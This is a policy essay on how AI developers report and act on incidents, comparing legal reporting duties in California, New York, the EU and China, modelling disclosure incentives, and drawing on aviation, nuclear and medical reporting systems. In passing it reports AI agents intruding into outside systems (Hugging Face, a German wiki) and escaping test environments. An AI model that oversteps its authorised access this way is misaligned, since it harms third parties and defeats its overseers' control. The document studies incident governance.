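China has had reporting rules for longer than the United States or the European Union. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists two that concern generative AI. Since January 2023, providers of deepfake services have had to remove illegal or harmful synthetic content, keep records and report the incident to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities in a timely way. Since August 2023, generative AI providers that detect illegal content or misuse have had to promptly stop the generation, fix the problem and inform the authorities.

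These rules require the provider to stop the harm as well as report it. But they focus on illegal content and bad actors, so a model that gave wrong medical advice, or agents that escaped a test environment, might not fit either rule. Separate Chinese cybersecurity rules could still apply. "Illegal content" in China also includes political speech, so a large number of reports there would not necessarily mean better safety.

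| Place | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | First deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only deception that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| New York | In force from January 1, 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours | As in California |
| EU, high-risk systems | Main rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Not covered |
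| EU, general-purpose models | In force | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Only as supporting data in a report |
| China | In force | Illegal content or misuse of generative AI | "Promptly" or "timely" | Not a trigger in these two rules |

None of these channels would routinely receive a report of an event like Google's intrusions, which the company says did no harm. A developer can usually report such a case to a government, but is not required to.

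### How wide the duty should be

Most critics of SB 53 want it to cover more. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the law as a critical first step. In its description of California's approach, companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. For this to work, the report argues, California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how officials should sort incoming incident reports among the design choices that will shape the system for years.

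Arnold and Llerena propose more specific rules, under which developers would report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They would also require reports of whatever would most change officials' understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety and security. They would focus more on models that companies use only internally, since these are often the most capable and may have the fewest safeguards. Because a statute can't list every future surprise, they would let an agency adjust what must be reported over time and investigate when a report raises questions.

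The reports would also have to include more detail. The authors list questions that officials would want answered about the Hugging Face case: how the company detected the breach, how long that took, whether similar incidents had happened before, how quickly it warned those affected, and what would have to change before testing resumed. These questions cover all of OpenAI's failures in May and June. A form with a question about earlier incidents could have prompted somebody at OpenAI to look for the observation that its July responders never heard about.

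The first argument for a narrower duty is the volume of reports. The policy analyst Adam Thierer said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that the right balance was probably a more focused approach, limited to critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum has called for precise definitions, including in slides that NIST has published, and worries that broad duties would discourage voluntary sharing. Both positions also support a narrower duty.

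The strength of the point about volume depends on which events must be reported. A law that required a report for each of the 9.2 million records flagged in the first pass of Anthropic's search would overwhelm any agency. But a duty to report every confirmed case of an AI agent entering somebody else's system without permission would have required Anthropic to file only four short reports for the year, and would not have depended on any theory of deception or catastrophic risk. A law can be both precise and broad if it defines reportable events by what happened rather than by what they might imply.

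The point about voluntary sharing is harder to assess because nobody outside the Forum can see how much its members share now. The Forum says it is not involved in mandatory reporting, so its channel can't replace a government's. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats how far a risk has materialised and how the law enforces reporting as separate design choices. A government could therefore require reports of actual intrusions and keep a voluntary, protected channel for near misses, which would answer much of the Forum's concern.

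Thierer also objects that reports could lead to lawsuits. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but its reporting section does not stop a court from ordering a company to produce one. US banks have more protection when they file suspicious activity reports. A representative of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, took the opposite view, telling Bloomberg Government that a company has evidence it acted reasonably if it takes part in a reporting system, learns from other companies' incidents and makes improvements.

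An incident report can help a company defend itself in court if the company then fixed the problem, but if it did nothing, the report helps the plaintiff by proving that the company knew. Lawmakers could reduce companies' fear of lawsuits by barring plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, while letting them prove the same facts from other records. This would make it harder for victims to prove their claims, especially where the report is the clearest account of what happened.

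Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to lower the burden. Companies could send a simple notice at first and a full report once the emergency is over. They could report less urgent events at regular intervals, sometimes combining them or leaving out identifying details. Clear rules could protect confidential information. Arnold and Llerena think each report should require less as the duty to report widens, with demanding disclosures reserved for the narrow categories that states already have.

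They would put the effort saved into getting reports to people who can use them. Agencies could warn companies that run the same vulnerable software, and the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, the Commission could have passed a report about a German wiki to American officials. California's attorney general has had to sue for a list of OpenAI's incidents, some of which the Commission may already have on file.

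## How missing procedures weaken the reasons to act

The law left most of the decisions in these cases to the companies. Google, for example, could choose whether to tell the public about its model's three intrusions, and it kept quiet for seven weeks. Such decisions depend largely on what a company stands to gain or lose, and procedures can change both.

The argument has four steps:

1. Acting on an incident costs the developer something. Stopping a system causes delay, and admitting a fault can bring lawsuits and bad publicity.
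2. Most of the value of the lesson goes to others, such as competitors with the same weakness and the people whom the next incident would have harmed.
3. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore sometimes do nothing, even when acting would do more good than harm overall.
4. Good procedures make acting cheaper or inaction riskier. Without them, the costs of acting remain and little weighs against them.

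*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) explains that a company that discloses incidents on its own suffers for it, mainly through bad publicity, while everyone who reads the account can use the lesson. Developers therefore have reason to publish mostly their successes, which gives the public and regulators a skewed picture of the risks.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) calls this a "classic collective action problem", and adds that a company has even less reason to share its incidents if it can't trust competitors to share theirs. Outsiders can't easily tell a company that has no incidents from one that hides them, so the only company to report may look the most dangerous.

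### When a developer would report

A simple formula makes the argument easier to test. A developer reports an incident if

*b* + *pL* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit to the developer itself, such as useful advice or goodwill, and *c* is the cost of reporting. The chance that the incident will come out anyway is *p*, and *L* is the added loss if it comes out after the company has kept quiet.

In an invented example, a developer would gain $4 million from reporting, but reporting would cost it $20 million. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost it a further $60 million. The expected benefit of reporting, in millions of dollars, is 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 10, which is less than the cost of 20, so the developer stays silent.

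Now suppose that nine other developers could each use the lesson to avoid 4 in losses. The report would be worth 40 in total, twice its cost, but the developer still wouldn't make it because 36 of the 40 would go to other companies. The total also excludes the benefit to the public, which may be the largest.

The ten companies would do better if they could all commit to reporting. If each has one such incident and they all report, each pays 20, gains 4 from its own report and 36 from the others', and ends up 20 ahead. If none reports, each expects to lose 6. Yet each company is 10 better off not reporting, whatever the other nine do. Goodwill may not solve this, since a company that fully approves of sharing still saves money by leaving it to the others.

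Two procedures could change the result. Confidential reporting, which keeps the company's name from the public, might cut the cost from 20 to 12. Inspection by outsiders who can see the company's records might raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%.

| Procedure | *b* + *pL* | *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 10 | 20 | Silence |
| Confidential reporting | 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 10 | 12 | Silence, by a small margin |
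| Inspection | 4 + 0.3 × 60 = 22 | 20 | A report, by a small margin |
| Both | 4 + 0.3 × 60 = 22 | 12 | A report, by a margin of 10 |

Confidentiality alone isn't enough here, because a company that expects its silence to go undetected has little reason to pay even 12 to report. Inspection alone is barely enough, and an extra 3 in legal fees would reverse the result. With confidentiality added, the developer reports when the chance of exposure is above about 13%, instead of about 27%, so inspectors need to catch only half as many silent companies.

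Confidentiality can make a report less useful, since removing the details that identify a company can also remove what others need to learn. If the nine other developers each learned half as much, the total benefit would fall from 40 to 22, still more than the report's cost of 12. Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral third party collect private information under a non-disclosure agreement and anonymise it, and that researchers look for patterns across incidents. With so few frontier developers, anonymity would be as hard to keep under this proposal as in Cal OES's yearly summaries.

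A legal duty to report adds a penalty to the cost of silence, but whether this changes a company's decision depends on the penalty's size. At a 10% chance of exposure, California's maximum of $1 million would add only 0.1 to the left side of the formula, too little to change the decision. The EU's maximum, $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, would add 30 and bring the left side to 40, enough to justify a report even without confidentiality or inspection. Both figures assume that regulators would impose the maximum, which they rarely need to do and might never do.

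Near misses are the hardest case because a company that hides one has no victim to answer to. Its loss from exposure may be only 5, say, instead of 60. Even with inspection and confidentiality, the left side is then 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, well below 12. Fines large enough to change this would be out of proportion to an event that hurt nobody. Reporting a near miss therefore has to put almost no burden on the company, with a short form, a known recipient and little risk that anyone will use the report against it.

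### What missing procedures change

The lack of a procedure can affect every part of the formula. If a company has no agreed recipient for a warning, reporting takes more effort because its staff and lawyers have to work out whom to tell and what to say. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had to ask the province for a police contact. If nobody keeps or checks the records, the chance of exposure falls. If no rule requires a report, a company that stays silent can say it broke none, so exposure does it less harm. And if nobody analyses reports and sends back advice, the company that reports gets little in return.

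Without a written trigger, nobody has to compare the costs and benefits of acting. This may be the most important effect of missing procedures, and the formula leaves it out because the formula applies only when somebody makes this comparison. An incident can go unreported because each person who knew about it assumed that reporting it was someone else's job. If a rule names an event, an owner and a deadline, not reporting becomes a decision that the owner has to defend.

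The formula helps explain when some companies spoke. Once a newspaper is about to publish, the chance of exposure is close to 100%, and its left side rises from 10 to 64. Google and Meta both confirmed their incidents when the press had the story, which fits the argument, although either company might also have changed its mind for other reasons.

The figures are only illustrative, because no company publishes what it expects to gain or lose from a report. Interests also differ within a company, and the employee who has to raise an alarm may have much more to lose than the company does.

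### The employee who has to stop a run

If nine out of ten alarms during a company's tests are false, an employee who stops the test every time will interrupt colleagues' work needlessly nine times out of ten. The tenth time, the employee may prevent a break-in, but it is hard to take credit for a break-in that never happened. An employee who lets every test run will usually be right, and if something goes wrong, everyone who saw the alert shares the blame.

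One serious intrusion can harm the company far more than nine lost afternoons, so the company would probably want the employee to stop the test each time. But the employee faces the personal consequences of the nine mistakes and gets almost none of the benefit. OpenAI's on-call staff may have faced similar incentives on June 27, when they advised against stopping the hacking test.

A written rule for when to act, such as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, corrects much of this. A colleague who loses an afternoon's work can complain about the rule but has less reason to blame the person who followed it.

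A trigger covers only the events its author foresaw. For anything else, employees need to be able to raise concerns without losing their jobs. Aviation, for instance, protects people who report their own honest mistakes. Employees at AI developers have weaker protection, and its limits are less clear.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

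The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face intrusion and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote in a letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

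Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to guard such details, especially a few months after agents compromised its network. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI dismissed someone over contact with the organisation it had assigned him to help.

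The dismissals may affect incident handling whichever account is right. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who deal with outside reviewers now know that a mistake about what they may share can get them fired. If they don't know exactly what the three did wrong, the safest response is to share less, including things the company would have allowed.

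A written rule on what staff may tell an outside reviewer, and whom to ask if they are unsure, would have made the case easier to judge and might have prevented it. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers at least part of this by letting employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. OpenAI could add a similar permission to its agreements with embedded assessors, excluding details such as passwords and network plans.

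*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to continue its pause on models until independent oversight exists. Such a letter puts pressure on a company but gives its employees no legal protection.

### What whistleblower law protects

In the view of Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, existing law protects California employees from dismissal when they raise a concern inside their company or take it to the government or law enforcement, but not when they go to the press or a private organisation. Bullock knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside AI safety group, and had no firm opinion on whether the dismissals were right.

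The three researchers therefore probably don't legally qualify as whistleblowers, if the disclosures at issue went to an outside group. Before relying on SB 53's ban on retaliation, an employee has to judge whether a danger is serious enough, which is difficult when the incident looks minor and the evidence is scattered among several teams. The May observation of OpenAI's message board might not have seemed serious enough.

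Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. There is a good case for this, since an employee could otherwise give trade secrets to any organisation that calls itself a safety group. But the people to whom disclosures are protected may not be able to do much with a technical warning. A police officer, for example, is unlikely to know whether a log of agents' messages is alarming. A state could approve a few qualified organisations to receive such disclosures under a duty of confidentiality. Employees could then take their warnings to experts, and companies would know in advance who might see their secrets.

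When current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger protection in June 2024, the company pointed to its existing anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Such a channel is useful, but its value depends on what happens to people whose identity becomes known. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher who wrote a memo about weak protection against espionage and shared it with OpenAI's board after a major security incident. He says that the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, OpenAI penalised an employee for raising a security concern with its own board.

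Former employees have also said that OpenAI once made departing staff give up the right to criticise it or risk losing vested shares worth millions. The company dropped that condition in 2024, after it became public. A senior researcher's shares can be worth more than many years' salary, so a law that only restores a lost job may not be enough to persuade them to speak out.

### What the AI Incident Database adds

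If developers lose more than they gain by acting on incidents, we would expect them to rarely volunteer an account of what went wrong. The AI Incident Database provides a partial test of this. Since early 2023, its editors have tagged official public responses from the companies involved, hoping these would contain the technical details that news reports lack.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a report tagged as a formal response. Among incidents added after the tagging began, the share was 5.8%.

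Even these figures are too high. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports and found that only five met the database's own definition, a direct and proactive acknowledgement by the developer or the organisation using the system. The others recorded reactions from victims, parents or legislators, or statements that journalists and regulators had obtained from a company. In those statements, companies often blamed a supplier or the user. For instance, one maker of sepsis-prediction software pointed out that hospitals could adjust it themselves.

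The five official responses weren't very informative either. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and a security company's report on a robot that hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn and improve but didn't explain what they had learned or what they would do differently. The database's editors had hoped companies would submit responses directly, but none of the tagged responses appeared to have arrived that way.

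Knowing who was responsible didn't seem to make a response more likely. The same organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with a response. Most of these were deepfakes, and the responses came from people other than the developer or deployer. In one case, parents, police and legislators reacted after fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school.

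Who suffered the harm may matter more to how developers respond. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations receive fuller responses than individual users do. Microsoft answered the Tay incident with a blog post, but opened an official investigation within a month of a later incident that harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues also found that large technology companies engaged more seriously with harm to users when a regulator had jurisdiction, and that the companies' other responses were missing or superficial.

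Both patterns fit the formula. An organisation can hire lawyers, cancel contracts and get journalists' attention, so a developer has more to lose by ignoring it, and a regulator can give the developer more to lose by ignoring an ordinary user. But the evidence is thin, because there are very few cases and a chatbot's offensive messages differ from an injury to another company in more ways than who was harmed.

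The database also includes only incidents that are already public. The low response rate suggests that companies volunteer little even after exposure, when they still face no penalty for staying silent. But it can't show how many incidents they successfully concealed, which matters more to the argument.

### Why a larger study found many more responses

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a much broader definition of a response and got a very different result. They collected 9,705 entries from three public repositories, 1,200 of them from the AI Incident Database, and took one news article for each. A language model found at least one reported response in 6,902 entries, or 71%.

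Their definition included actions by anyone, such as a lawsuit, an arrest or a regulator's fine, and promises that a company might never have kept. Between a third and 45% of the classified entries, depending on the repository, involved courts, police, regulators or legislators. Only about 20 to 25% involved somebody restricting or withdrawing an AI system. The 71% is compatible with the low rate of official accounts by developers and deployers that Richards and colleagues found, because much of the reported action came from other parties.

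Popchanovska and colleagues counted denial and avoidance separately, covering cases in which the responsible party rejected blame, denied the harm, refused to act, or left a known harm unaddressed or undisclosed. These made up 288 of the study's 23,994 response labels, or 1.2%, and appeared in 3.3 to 4.4% of classified entries, depending on the repository. The researchers think this is an undercount, since a company's silence or delay rarely produces a news article.

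A company can also fix its system without remedying the harm. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline acknowledged that the chatbot had misled him and said it would update it, but did not grant the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia then ordered it to pay about C$812. The airline had its own reasons to correct the chatbot, since more wrong promises would cost it money, but it had much less reason to pay one customer until someone with authority required it to.

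### How news coverage distorts the figures

Both studies depend on news reports, which favour incidents that are surprising or controversial. The AI Incident Database is also almost entirely in English, and a few contributors supply many of its reports. An unpublicised failure in a benefits office may never appear in this data, even if it harms more people than a chatbot's offensive joke.

Some of the bias makes companies look less responsive than they are. Engineers may quickly retrain a model, add a monitor or change a test without announcing it, and journalists would not know. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their records probably understate such internal work and overstate lawsuits and fines, which leave public documents.

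Other omissions make companies look better than they are, since incidents that a company kept secret can't lower its response rate. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so neither 5.8% nor 71% is a reliable estimate of how often developers act on incidents.

Even counting incidents is difficult. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that editors rely on incomplete public reports and can't avoid uncertainty about causes and severity. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. A popular chatbot raises the same problem, because a small error rate can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. A response rate per incident therefore depends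 partly on how editors divide harm into incidents.

Better evidence would have to come from inside companies. Embedded assessors could sample internal alarms and check how many led to a stopped run, a repair, a notice to victims or a report. The sample would include incidents that never reached the press, and would show whether a company had fixed a problem without announcing it or had done nothing.

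### Objections to the argument

Some developers disclose incidents even when no law clearly requires it. Anthropic searched its records without being prompted by an alert, found three intrusions and published an account within about a week. Its incentives may have been unusual. It presents itself as safety-conscious, so candour may bring it more goodwill, and three outside organisations and a supplier would soon know about the intrusions anyway. Its staff may also have thought that disclosure was right. The argument that missing procedures weaken the reasons to act doesn't require everyone to be selfish, but no evidence could refute it if its supporters explained every disclosure by some hidden benefit.

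Comparing incidents at the same company is a fairer test. OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face intrusion one day after discovering it was involved. It confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after outsiders had revealed it, although Nolan writes that the company had reportedly known for months. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and involved law enforcement, while the wiki's volunteer moderators didn't know whose agents they were dealing with. The formula would predict this difference in disclosure, but the Hugging Face intrusion was also more serious, which could explain some of it.

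The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to prevent harm and repair faults, but its effect on reporting is less clear, because a report can become evidence against the company that files it. Suppose that lawsuits add 20 to the cost of exposure after silence and 10 to the cost of reporting. The expected cost of silence rises from 10 to 12, but the cost of reporting rises from 20 to 30, so the developer has even more reason to stay silent. Liability encourages reporting only if the added loss from exposure, multiplied by the chance of exposure, is greater than the added cost of reporting. Victims also can't sue over harm they don't know about, and people wrongly turned down by an automated system may never learn that AI was involved.

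A more troubling objection is that a broad duty to report could discourage companies from looking for problems. Finding a flaw early benefits a developer because it can repair the flaw before anything goes wrong. But if the burden of reporting the flaw outweighs that benefit, the developer does better not to look. Without the duty, it would have found the flaw and repaired it quietly. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar worry about companies' assessments of their internal use of AI.

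This is a strong argument against a duty that punishes discovery, but a weaker one against reporting duties in general. If a confidential report cost only 12, the same developer would gain 3 from each discovery. The law could also require companies to look for incidents by keeping logs, monitoring tests and searching old records after a serious incident elsewhere. Inspectors could then impose heavier penalties on a company that failed to search than on one that searched and found something. Anthropic's review of about 481 million records is the kind of effort the law should encourage, and treating each finding as an offence would make such reviews less likely.

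A procedure may exist only on paper. OpenAI had an incident response plan, on-call staff and an anonymous hotline before July 2026, and its agents still reached Hugging Face. A weak procedure can do harm if regulators take it as a reason not to check. Procedures may also be missing because companies with little wish to act on incidents avoid writing rules that would oblige them to, in which case a better template would change very little.

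Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that systems for sharing incidents wouldn't be enough by themselves, and that organisations would also have to become more reliable internally. They recommend that developers publicise their procedures and share incidents routinely rather than case by case. Outsiders can check a routine more easily because they can notice when it stops.

The best evidence that a procedure is real is a record of its use. A developer could publish how many test runs its staff stopped in the past year and how many of those stops were false alarms. Assessors could ask the staff who raised false alarms what happened to them afterwards. If a company runs thousands of tests and never stops one by mistake, its staff are probably waiting until they are certain something is wrong, and by then an intrusion may have been under way for days.

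## How aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity handle incidents

Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity have each spent decades trying to get people to report mistakes early and to make sure someone acts on the reports. AI researchers often propose copying their systems, especially aviation's. But the systems differ considerably, and there is less evidence that they prevent harm than their reputation suggests.

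### Aviation: what happens to a near miss

In the autumn of 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early because its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. It narrowly missed a mountaintop and landed safely. The airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, and everyone on board died.

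The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that crash, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA has run it since April 1976. Pilots might hesitate to report their own mistakes to the FAA because it can suspend their licences. NASA cannot suspend licences, and ASRS bars its analysts and managers from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

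If the first Dulles crew made its mistake today, the captain could report it on a form, online or by post, under the procedure in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA staff would first check whether the report concerned a crime or an accident. They would send a crime report to the FAA and the Justice Department, and an accident report to the FAA and accident investigators, with the reporter's name attached in both cases. The crew's near miss was neither, so the report would stay with NASA.

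The form has a strip with the captain's name and contact details, so an analyst can ask the captain questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly sends the anonymised facts to the FAA and others who can act on them. In 1974 such a warning would have concerned one confusing clearance on one approach, and six weeks would probably have been enough time to warn other airlines.

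Reports can also appear in a public database or a monthly newsletter. One issue of the newsletter, NASA ASRS's *CALLBACK*, describes a private pilot's solo flight into the controlled airspace around an airport. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. The other reports are useful for finding patterns, but NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify them, so somebody else has to investigate before changing a rule.

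The captain's protection is narrower than immunity. The FAA promises not to seek the report or use it as evidence, but if it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still investigate and record a violation. It waives the fine or suspension only if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found a violation by the same person in the previous five years.
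- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The 10-day limit is clever because pilots often have to decide whether to report before they know if anyone noticed. Reporting takes only the time needed to fill in a form, and the stamped receipt can save the pilot's licence if the FAA finds out. Nothing in the California law gives an AI developer a comparable reason to report a near miss promptly.

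#### The EU's just culture rule

Since 2015, EU Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation staff to report many kinds of safety events, including near misses, within 72 hours. They normally report to their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original report.

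The regulation pairs this duty with just culture, the rule that honest mistakes reported in good faith are not punished while recklessness is. People's actions are judged against their training and experience, and the rule does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers generally may not penalise staff because of a report. The American waiver, by contrast, covers only penalties from the FAA. But national criminal law still applies in Europe, so a pilot there can't be certain that a prosecutor will see an error the way the airline does.

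A rule like this would suit the OpenAI staff who advised on June 27 that a hacking test need not stop. If they had made an honest misjudgement given their training, they could explain their reasoning without fearing for their jobs, and the company would learn what its instructions had left unclear. The rule would not protect an employee who knowingly switched off a monitor to finish an experiment.

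#### When people die

Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately. The board, which is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. Federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

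On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by the NTSB's chairwoman (Homendy, 2026), describes how investigators ruled out causes one by one, including fatigue, weather and mechanical failure, and then compared what the controller had said with what the helicopter's crew could have heard. The controller had said the jet was "circling" to another runway, but that word is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. Without the cockpit recording, investigators might have concluded that the crew had ignored a clear order.

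The board also found that people had recognised the danger before the collision. The FAA held reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). After one aeroplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that the board heard managers had often discouraged staff from filing reports because "it made the facility look bad".

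Aviation, which has the most admired reporting system of any industry in the world, therefore made much the same mistake as OpenAI did between May and July 2026, on a larger scale and over several years. It collected the warnings, but the people who could have acted on them didn't. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) announced 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Six months later, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the gaps. The FAA had closed part of the helicopter route after the crash, but the NTSB can't compel it to do the rest.

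#### Whether aviation reporting saves lives

Near Burbank, California, the FAA did act on warning signs. It used AI tools to find places where helicopters and aeroplanes mixed, and lowered the traffic pattern at a neighbouring airport by 200 feet. Preliminary results showed fewer automatic collision alerts, and the FAA made the change permanent in January 2026, according to PRISM's *SafetyWire FEB 2026* (2026). The results are encouraging, but they come from a before-and-after comparison at one site, and traffic may have changed for other reasons.

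The evidence for ASRS as a whole is even weaker. Its reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, but NASA ASRS concedes that no one can know how many accidents it has prevented. Flying became far safer over the same half-century, but engines, training, radar and collision-warning systems also improved, so the trend shows only a correlation.

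Copying the design doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. NASA runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, as Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA, by contrast, had involved airlines and unions in its system from the start.

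### Nuclear power: peer review with money behind it

The US nuclear industry had a near miss similar to the one at Dulles. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania received no useful warning about the event. Eighteen months later, they faced a similar stuck valve and made a similar mistake, and the reactor core partially melted.

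Plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It analyses events at each plant and sends the lessons to the others. An INPO team that includes staff from other companies also visits each plant about every two years to observe and interview employees. The team reports to the plant's management, and INPO gives the plant a confidential rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, so a poor rating is still embarrassing.

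A poor INPO rating can also raise an operator's insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the operators, considers INPO's assessments when it sets them. Under a separate federal scheme, every reactor operator must help pay for an accident at any plant if it is costly enough. Operators therefore have a direct financial interest in seeing dangerous faults fixed at competitors' plants. AI developers have no such arrangement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how researchers have studied these liability and insurance rules as models for dealing with catastrophic AI failures.

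INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down. Operators must tell the commission about a declared emergency within an hour, and about less urgent events within four or eight hours, depending on the type. A written report normally follows within 60 days. Operators know that the commission may step in if INPO's private criticism fails.

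Unplanned automatic shutdowns in the United States fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also ordered many safety improvements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience and better training simulators. Peer review can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the steel reactor lid in one place, after years of visits by both INPO and the commission.

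The Frontier Model Forum looks a little like INPO, since its members also pay for a private body that circulates warnings. Its published agreement doesn't provide for members to inspect one another, and that would be difficult to add because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect their plants. An outside body such as METR could inspect AI developers instead, and insurers could charge more for a developer that had never rehearsed a shutdown.

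### Medicine: most harm goes unreported

In the United States, drug makers have 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious and unexpected reaction to a drug. Medical device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices.

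Doctors and patients may report to the FDA but usually don't have to. Manufacturers file an estimated 90% of the reports in the agency's central database because the law requires them to, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite. The FDA keeps the names of patients and voluntary reporters private, and under its rules, a device report is not an admission of fault. The agency can inspect a manufacturer, change a drug's warnings or seek a recall. Hospitals mostly investigate mistakes in treatment themselves, and the United States has no medical equivalent of the NTSB.

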